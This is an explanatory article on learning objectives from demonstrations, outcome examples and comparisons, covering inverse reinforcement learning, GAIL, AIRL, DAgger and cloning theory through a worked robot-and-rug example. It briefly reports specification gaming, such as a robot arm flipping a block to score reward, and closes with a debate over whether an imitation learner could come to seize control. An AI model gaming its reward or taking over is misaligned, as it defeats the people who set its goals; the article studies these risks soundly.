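# Learning objectives from demonstrations and outcome examples, compared with inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

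## What can people give a machine to show it what they want?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which people supply evidence of what they want and an algorithm turns that evidence into an objective for a machine to pursue. A person can give a demonstration by performing the task while the machine records it. They can give outcome examples, which are photographs or other observations of the world with the task already done. Or they can give a comparison by watching two attempts and saying which was better. Researchers developed most of these methods for robots and for programs that play games. Developers of language models now use demonstrations and comparisons too. In their case, a demonstration is a written answer, and a comparison is a judgement about which of two answers is better.

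The simplest way to use a demonstration is to train the machine to copy the person's actions, without inferring an objective. The other methods try to infer what the person wanted. All of these methods require some input from the person and make assumptions about how people behave.

### Why people do not simply write the objective down

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot or a program) learns by trial and error to act in ways that score higher under a rule called the reward function. A programmer usually writes this rule, so the score covers only what the programmer thought to include.

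*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A more complete reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

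Agents have improved greatly since 2017, but the difficulty remains. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, many of them cases of this kind. The paper argues that foundation models, large models trained on internet-scale data, have not resolved the problem and can make it worse.

A designer who lists everything that matters in a task must still decide how much weight to give each item. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Most drivers could not say how many seconds of delay they would accept for a wider gap to the next car, although they make that trade-off every time they drive.

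People can tell a machine what they want in words. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that language models can now write reward functions. This saves labour, but an instruction can leave things out as easily as a formula can, and whoever gives it then relies on the model to guess the rest. The case for learning the objective is that people can often tell whether a job has been done properly even when they could not have defined "properly" beforehand.

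### A robot, a cup and a rug

Suppose a robot must carry a cup across a room to a cupboard, and a rug lies on the direct path. The state of the room at any moment is where the robot stands and whether the cup is in the cupboard. In each state the robot takes an action, such as moving left, and a new state follows. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each state or step, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its return.

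In this room, each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, delivery adds g = 10, and crossing the rug subtracts k = 5. The robot can choose from three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug and deliver the cup | 2 | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 |
| Go round the rug and deliver the cup | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

Going round the rug is best, but a designer who forgot about the rug would write a reward function that gives 8 for crossing it and 6 for going round. A robot that optimised this function perfectly would walk over the rug every time.

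Some tasks have no natural end, and their returns can grow without limit. The usual remedy, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains with a robot of its own, is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. If r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the fourth step would count for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 instead of 10. The cup task takes at most four steps, so the example uses γ = 1, and every reward counts in full.

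A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each action. For a small room, it could be a written list. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing trend among robot builders of using a single neural network that maps sensor readings directly to actions. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is "expected" because a slippery floor or a moving cat can make the same policy produce different trajectories on different days.

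A value function, which is easy to confuse with reward, gives each state the return that the robot can expect from there onward. The first step on the way round the rug has a reward of −1, but the robot's starting square has a value of 6 under the best policy, because the value includes all the rewards still to come.

The robot's programmer has supplied the step cost. Nobody has supplied g or k, which only the owner of the cup and the rug knows.

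### Four routes from a person to a machine

Yu and colleagues group work on learning rewards from people by whether people supply demonstrations, goals or preferences. Copying the demonstrated behavior also belongs on this list. It yields no reward function, but it starts from the same demonstrations and is the obvious method to try before anything more elaborate.

Behavioural cloning copies the person through supervised learning, which is learning from examples with the right answer attached. Each example is a state from a demonstration, and the answer is the action the person took there. Nobody has to explain why the person went round the rug, and the robot learns to go round it without estimating g or k. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* list the drawbacks: the method involves no reasoning about outcomes, the demonstrator's body may move in ways the robot's cannot, and for some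 tasks nobody can provide a demonstration.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to look for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been the best choice, or close to it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning must then turn that reward function into a policy. This makes IRL less direct, but the reward function may still apply when the surroundings change, for example after someone moves the furniture.

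Cloning and IRL both need somebody who can do the task. With outcome examples, the person has to show only what the result should be and need not know how to bring it about (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *Variational Inverse Control with Events*). A person with two arms can prepare examples for a robot with one, and Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, add that people could also search the internet for examples. A common technique trains a classifier to separate the examples from other states and uses its score as the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues skip that step and directly learn a value function, which estimates the probability that the robot will have solved the task at some later point.

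A kind of state may appear often in the person's examples because it nearly always counts as success, or merely because the person spends a lot of time there. The examples alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the method must assume something about how often the person visits each state.

Comparisons suit tasks that people can recognise but not perform. Almost anyone can say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip, though few people could steer a simulated robot through one joint by joint. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the judgements so far while the agent trains on the current version of it, and the agent's new attempts supply the next clips to judge. Each judgement is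 easy, but according to the slides from Stanford, somebody may have to keep judging while training runs, which usually takes more human time than providing a batch of demonstrations or examples.

| Route | What the person supplies | What the person must be able to do | What the method assumes about the person | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations (behavioural cloning) | Recordings of the task, with the action at every step | Do the task, using actions that the robot also has | Their actions are worth repeating | A policy |
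| Inferring a reward from demonstrations (IRL) | The same recordings | Do the task well, or nearly so | Their actions come close to the best available for what they want | A reward function, which reinforcement learning then turns into a policy |
| Learning from outcome examples | Observations of the world with the task done | Find or recognise a finished result | Each example is a success; many methods also assume that the person and the robot visit the same states equally often | A reward function or a value function |
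| Learning from comparisons | Judgements of which of two attempts is better | Tell a better attempt from a worse one | They usually prefer the attempt with the higher return, and err more often when the two are close | Usually a reward function; some methods go straight to a policy |

### What the evidence says depends on what else the person could have done

No method that infers an objective can do without the assumptions in the fourth column. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives the reason: reward functions are not directly observable in any kind of data. A recording shows what somebody did. To infer what that person wanted, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's actions or judgements depend on their wishes.

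The most common model treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They usually pick a good option, and the worse an option is, the less often they pick it. Real people may not behave this way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this model covers both demonstrations and comparisons, provided that the algorithm also has the right choice set, the options the person was choosing from. When people compare two clips, the choice set is those two clips, but when they give a demonstration, they implicitly choose from all the trajectories they could have performed. Roboticists still use this approach. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models both kinds of evidence as Boltzmann-rational choices.

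The choice set strongly affects what the robot with the cup can learn. If the owner demonstrates the way round the rug when they could have crossed it or stayed in their chair, the robot can infer that delivering the cup is worth the walk and that avoiding the rug is worth a detour. The robot can learn what the finished job looks like from a photograph of the cup in the cupboard, but it learns nothing about the rug. If the owner compares a delivery across the rug with one round it and prefers the second, the robot can infer that avoiding the rug is worth a detour. It can't infer anything about how much delivery is worth, because the cup reaches the cupboard in both cases.

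Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a rug in a small grid world. Their comparison rules out every reward function that favors walking over the rug, but it gives no information about the value of reaching the goal, because both trajectories end there. Their demonstration also rules out reward functions that penalize reaching the goal, because some of the alternative trajectories never reach it.

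People can give a machine more than one kind of evidence. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) built an algorithm that learns from both comparisons and demonstrations, including demonstrations of what not to do. They found that a mixture often worked better than a single kind.

People can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching conveys some aspects of a task better than others. The usual response is to ask the person to teach again, which puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot ask for comparisons that target the aspects still unclear, each with an explanation of what to look at. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, these targeted comparisons outperformed those chosen by a standard method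 by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, targeting the comparisons and explaining them each improved the reward function the robot learned, and each made the other more effective.

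## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

For example, a robot might record its owner carrying a cup round a rug. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) combines that recording with a model of the room, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and where every action leads. The model lacks only the reward function, which IRL tries to infer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so any reward function that makes it optimal is a valid answer.

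In the cup example, with the step cost fixed at 1, going round returns g − 4, crossing returns g − 2 − k, and staying put returns 0. Going round is therefore best exactly when k is at least 2 and g is at least 4. The true values, g = 10 and k = 5, meet both conditions, but so do g = 5 and k = 500.

If the step cost is also unknown, the robot can set every reward to zero. All three trajectories then have a return of 0, so going round is optimal because no other trajectory does better. The same reward function would fit an owner who always crossed the rug or one who never left the chair.

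### How Ng and Russell excluded the zero reward

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved. Suppose that the person takes action 1 in every state. (This loses nothing, because the labels are arbitrary.) The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the person's action and under an alternative action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the person carries on as observed. The condition therefore means that the person's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, every value is also zero, so the condition holds.

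Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the reward functions that pass. They favoured the one that puts the widest gap in value between the person's action and the next best one. They also capped the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the gap. They penalised the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes most states' rewards to exactly zero and leaves a simpler function. Finding the best reward function under these rules is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

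These preferences rule out the zero reward, but they are not evidence about the person. Suppose g and k can be at most 10. The gap between going round and the next best trajectory is the smaller of k − 2 and g − 4, so it is largest when g = 10 and k is at least 8. A light penalty on size then selects k = 8 because of the cap of 10, although the owner's true k is 5.

### Matching the person's results without knowing the reward

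A separate reward for each state soon becomes unmanageable, so Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the cup, these could be deliveries, rug crossings and steps, with weights w = (10, −5, −1). The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature when the robot follows π. Going round has μ = (1, 0, 4), and its return is

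w · μ = 10 × 1 − 5 × 0 − 1 × 4 = 6

If the robot's policy has the same feature expectations as the person's, the two policies earn the same return under every w. The robot can then do as well as the person without knowing what the person wants. If the two sets of feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a match as follows:

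1. Choose any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The cup example shows how the algorithm works if we leave out steps and keep two features, deliveries and rug crossings. The owner scores (1, 0). The robot starts by staying put, which scores (0, 0), and the weights that best separate the two are (1, 0), which reward only delivery. Both routes earn the same reward under these weights. If the robot takes the shorter one, across the rug, it scores (1, 1), and the weights that best separate the owner from both attempts are then about (0.71, −0.71). With these weights, the robot goes round the rug and matches the owner's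 score exactly, so the algorithm stops.

The robot now behaves correctly, but its weights make crossing a rug as bad as a delivery is good, while for the owner it is half as bad. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the person's reward, and its guarantee covers only performance. The numbers of iterations and demonstrations it needs depend on the number of features but not on the number of states.

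The researchers tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the style in which the driver tried to hit other cars. These signs make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee them.

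An essay on the method, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, treats the weights as a classifier that separates the person's behaviour from the robot's attempts so far. The robot then looks for behaviour that the classifier would label as the person's. Later researchers built algorithms on this idea.

### Giving each possible reward a probability

People make mistakes, and an owner who usually goes round the rug may sometimes cut across it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not require a perfect demonstrator, and they did not try to pick a single reward function. They start with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before anyone has seen the person act, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

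P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that someone with reward function R would take the observed action a in state s. Ramachandran and Amir make it proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, applied one action at a time.

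Suppose the robot is given g = 10 and assigns probability 1/2 to each of k = 0 and k = 5. The owner chooses once among the three trajectories, with β = 1.

| Trajectory | Return if k = 0 | Probability if k = 0 | Return if k = 5 | Probability if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug and deliver the cup | 8 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Go round the rug and deliver the cup | 6 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.002 |

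If k = 0, the probability of going round is e⁶ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁰) = 403 / 3,385 = 0.12. If k = 5, it is e⁶ / (e³ + e⁶ + e⁰) = 403 / 425 = 0.95. The owner goes round. The even prior odds cancel, and the probability that k = 5 becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12) = 0.89

A second trip round the rug squares both likelihoods and raises the probability that k = 5 to 0.98. If the owner then crossed the rug once, the probability would fall to 0.77. Under Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour, that crossing would rule out k = 5.

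The same trip is evidence that the owner cares about delivery. If the robot knew that k = 5 and initially considered g = 10 and g = 0 equally likely, seeing one trip round the rug would raise the probability of g = 10 to 0.98, because an owner who did not care about delivery would almost certainly have stayed put.

All these figures depend on β. With β = 0.1, which describes a much less reliable owner, the first trip would raise the probability of k = 5 only from 0.5 to 0.55. A later section covers how a wrong assumption of this kind affects the result.

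The prior lets the designer encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably have little or no reward, and one with peaks at the low and high ends if a few goal states probably have high rewards. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method. If the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero.

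A robot that has a probability for each reward function can minimise its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. After one demonstration, the average k is 0.89 × 5 = 4.4, so crossing returns 3.6 on average and going round returns 6. The robot therefore goes round. It would also have gone round before the demonstration, when the average k was 2.5, but going round was then better by only half a point.

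### Maximum entropy and the gradient that most methods still use

If the owner crosses the rug on one trip in twenty, no single fixed route matches the average feature counts. A mixture of routes can, but in a larger room many different mixtures would match equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that feature matching gives no reason to prefer one of them. They chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the feature counts allow and so adds no preference that the demonstrations do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory ζ with feature totals f(ζ) is

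P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and higher returns are exponentially more likely. The cup's owner makes only one choice, so the probabilities in the table above apply here too.

The two models differ when routes share a beginning. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which start along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route on its own road gets a half and the others get a quarter each. Under this second model, the route with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable.

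To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of that probability, for one demonstration, is w · f(ζ) − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of the features over all trajectories, weighted by their probability under the current w. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | w) f(ζ)

where f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations. In words, it is the observed features minus the expected features. If the person does something less often than the current weights predict, the update lowers its weight.

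In the cup example, g is fixed at 10 and k starts at 0. The model predicts 0.88 rug crossings per trip, but the owner made none, so the gradient on the rug's weight is −0.88 and k rises. At k = 5, the model predicts 0.05 crossings and the gradient is nearly zero. If the owner always goes round the rug, the gradient never reaches zero and k keeps rising slowly without limit. If the owner crosses on one trip in twenty, k settles at about 4.9. The algorithm therefore needs occasional crossings to estimate how much the owner minds crossing the rug. Without them, it can infer only that the owner minds enough to go round it.

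Designers can prevent this drift by penalising large weights. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) still uses the difference between expected and observed features, but adds a term that pulls every weight towards zero. The strength of this term helps determine k.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from the start and destination. For 53% of these trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 51% for the next-best method and 43% for predicting the fastest route. The model's lead over the other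 IRL methods was small but statistically significant. Its larger lead over the fastest-route prediction suggests that the drivers cared about more than time.

### The planning problem inside every update

Finding the expected features in the cup example requires calculating three exponentials. But on a map of Pittsburgh, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible end states to find how likely each turn is, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road. They have to repeat both passes whenever the weights change.

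Other IRL methods also require a lot of computation. Abbeel and Ng solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every iteration. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the average reward by sampling thousands of reward functions, and they need the optimal return of every action for each one. They save work by taking small steps from one reward function to the next, so the old policy is often still optimal, and when it isn't, a few corrections are usually enough. Ziebart and colleagues save time by considering only reasonably good routes.

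These savings help when the programmer has an exact model of where each action leads. Nobody has such a model for a walking robot with many joints, so the robot must learn by trial and error, and each update of the reward could require a complete training run.

### Using a classifier's score as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether a robot that only has to imitate someone needs the reward. They showed that if IRL finds a reward without restricting its form, and reinforcement learning then optimises it, the resulting policy visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the person does. An algorithm can therefore aim for this match directly, without first finding the reward.

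Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a neural network as a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the learner rather than the person. The learner's reward is −log D, which is higher when the discriminator rates the behaviour as more likely to be the person's. In each round, the learner makes some attempts, the discriminator takes one training step to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and the learner's policy takes one small step towards a higher reward, so GAIL never solves the whole planning problem for a fixed reward.

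Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from another trained program. On the hardest task, which was learning to move a humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL reduced the need for demonstrations more than the need for practice, since it took about as many trials in the simulator as the demonstrator had taken to learn from the true reward.

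GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward, because the discriminator's score is useful only during training. Once the learner behaves exactly like the person, the discriminator can't distinguish between them, and D is 0.5 for every state and action. A robot trained on that score in a new room would get the same score for choosing the cupboard or the rug, so it wouldn't learn to prefer the cupboard.

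To keep the reward, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built it into the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, defines D the other way round, as the probability that a state and action came from the person:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The learner's own probability of the action, π(a | s), is already known, so training can change only f. The learner receives log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Here f serves as the reward, and the −log π(a | s) term encourages variety in the learner's actions, as the maximum-entropy model requires. When the learner matches the person, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f equals log π(a | s) and so still ranks the actions.

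On its own, this f may only encode which actions the person took in that particular environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into

f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The function h absorbs the progress that a step makes towards later rewards, and r keeps the reward of the state itself. They proved that r recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if actions have certain outcomes, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. How much a reward can remain ambiguous outside these conditions is a question for a later section.

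Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward made the ant crawl on its hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's old policy failed to move the ant forward and scored −59. On tasks where nothing changed, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. On a simulated running cheetah, however, AIRL scored 892 when its reward could depend only on states, compared with 1,840 when it could also depend on actions.

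| Method | Work needed for each update of the reward | What it returns | Can the reward be used again elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, known policy | None, because one linear programme finds the reward | A reward function | Yes, but heuristics choose among the rewards that fit |
| Abbeel and Ng | A full reinforcement learning problem | Policies that match the person's results | Not reliably, because the weights may be wrong |
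| Ramachandran and Amir | The best policy for each sampled reward, starting from the last one | A probability for each reward function | Yes, usually as an average |
| Ziebart and colleagues | A backward and a forward pass through the model | Reward weights and a policy | Yes, wherever the same features matter |
| Ho and Ermon (GAIL) | One small policy step and new trials | A policy | No |
| Fu and colleagues (AIRL) | A policy update and new trials | A reward function and a policy | Yes, most safely if it depends only on the state |

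### Recent ways to shorten the loop

*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the interaction between reward and policy as the main obstacle to efficient IRL, and describes it as two nested problems. The inner problem finds a policy for the current reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward until that policy fits the demonstrations. An algorithm can solve the inner problem fully each time, or it can take one policy step for each reward step. The second approach has a finite-time convergence guarantee.

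It can also calculate how the finished policy would shift if the reward changed slightly, and use that to choose a better reward step. This normally requires the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of the policy's parameters, or a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters. The paper proves that the Hessian is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the probability of a trajectory, if the policy's parameters can represent the best policy for the current reward and the algorithm has found that policy exactly. The new method uses the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian. The tests compare it with the one-step approach, at equal computing budgets, on balancing a pole on a cart and on a textbook control problem. Pole balancing was one of the simpler tasks on which Ho and Ermon tested GAIL,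 and is far easier than their humanoid task.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop. It uses the same Boltzmann model as the older methods, in which a person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). Under this model, log π(a | s) and Q(s, a) differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state. A small change in the action, such as turning the wheel one degree further, therefore changes both by the same amount, so they have the same slope. The method fits a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to the demonstrated actions and uses it to estimate the slope of log π. It then finds a Q-function with matching slopes and recovers a reward from that. Each component is trained only once, and no learner has to practise in between.

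The slopes show how actions compare within a state, but not how good one state is compared with another, so the method needs further steps to recover a reward. The method also depends heavily on how well the diffusion model has learned the owner's choices. The model has no demonstrated actions from which to estimate a slope in parts of the room the owner never entered.

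## When is inferring a reward better than copying the demonstrations?

A robot that copies its owner by behavioural cloning doesn't need a reward function, a model of the room or any practice. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires far more, so it is worth using only where cloning fails or isn't good enough.

### How small mistakes compound

A program that mislabels 1% of its test photographs should mislabel about 1% of new ones if they come from the same source. A cloned policy breaks this condition because its own actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose the owner never stepped on the rug while recording. If the robot takes one wrong step and ends up there, it has no example to follow, and its next action may take it even further from the states in the recording.

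Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. The square has a simple origin. The learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and after that mistake it may pay the full cost for up to T more steps.

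Some tasks are this bad. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses each answer as the input for the next. If the learner errs 1% of the time when its input is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and 29 over 100, which is more than fifty times as many mistakes in a sequence ten times as long.

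### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect examples in the states that the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator and clone a first policy.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those states.
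4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy on the whole set and return to step 2.

The owner of the cup would now have to say what the robot should do when it is standing on the rug, and the robot would learn to step off. The bound on the extra cost shrinks from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A step onto the rug loses a few points however long the task is, so u is small. If the robot drops the cup and breaks it, no later action can repair the damage, so u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's.

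One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. Further laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of new labels per round, and after 15 rounds it had produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone therefore had no example of standing right against an obstacle, and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies learned to get free because earlier versions had got stuck and the planner had labelled those states.

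DAgger helped much less with reading handwriting, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the learner's earlier answers affect only one part of its input, the predicted previous letter. Cloning works better when the learner's actions have less effect on its later input.

### Later theory narrows the gap

DAgger needs a demonstrator who stays available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether cloning is much worse than DAgger. The standard analysis assumes that the learner minimises the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues instead analysed the logarithmic loss, which many practitioners already use and which penalises the learner by −log π(a | s) for each demonstrated action. Added up over a trajectory, this loss measures how probable the policy makes the whole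 demonstration, so the proof can compare complete trajectories.

Let H be the number of steps, n the number of demonstrations and M the number of policies that the learner could choose from. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the guarantees on how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator are, up to a constant:

| Method | Shortfall in total reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions | H² log M / n |
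| Cloning with the logarithmic loss | H log M / n |
| DAgger | μH log M / n |

Here μ corresponds to u, the reward lost through one wrong action. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as in a task that gives reward only for delivery, cloning's guarantee does not depend on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on logarithmic-loss cloning without further assumptions about the policies. When they cloned a simulated walker and a player of the Atari game BeamRider, the clones' shortfall in reward, with rewards rescaled for length, stayed level or fell slightly as the tasks grew longer.

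These results require the demonstrator to always do the same thing in the same state, one of the learner's possible policies to match the demonstrator's exactly, and the learner to use the same parameters at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, the quadratic dependence on the number of steps returns. It can also return when the demonstrator's actions vary in the same state, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

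The racing game probably failed the second condition. Its controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to capture how a person steers. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning really is unstable in practice, and think current theory is too coarse to explain why. Compounding error is therefore a stronger objection to cloning with a small or poorly matched model than with a large network and plenty of data. It is also only an indirect argument for inferring a reward, since DAgger corrects much of the error without one.

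### What a reward adds

A reward function is more clearly useful when the surroundings change. If the owner moves the rug from the direct path to the detour, the clone still takes the detour and now walks over the rug every time. A robot that has learned what deliveries and rug crossings are worth can replan and take the direct path, which is now clear.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes a similar failure in a driving simulation. Every demonstration turned left or right, but the test required driving straight on. The researchers gave the imitator an unusual advantage: it had the exact policy behind each demonstration and could use whichever scored best on the new task. It still failed, because none of those policies drove straight. The paper's method, CoCoRL, succeeded by inferring a safe driver's limits from the demonstrations, then planning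 within them using a reward that the researchers supplied. The experiment therefore supports inferring something more general than actions, though here that was a set of constraints rather than a reward.

A reward can also let the robot do better than its owner. An owner who crosses the rug on one trip in twenty earns 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 3 = 5.85 on average, and a perfect clone earns the same. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the occasional crossing as a slip and estimates k at about 4.9. The best policy for that reward always goes round and earns 6. This is an improvement only if the crossings were slips, and not if the owner crossed the rug deliberately when in a hurry.

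Cloning has no comparable way to outperform the demonstrators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect that a model trained purely to imitate people would exceed their abilities.

### What an imitator does not go looking for

A planner with a reward function searches for the highest-scoring plan, even if no person would consider it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) base their case for imitation on the difference between such a planner and a program that imitates people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a program that took such control and let everyone die would be doing so extremely poorly.

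Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that something inside an imitator could still take over. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by David Krueger, which argues that a model trained to copy human decisions well should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, "achieve X" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the model may learn the first and pursue X by any means. They reply that the model has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure X. They argue that a model clever enough to seize those resources should also notice this difference.

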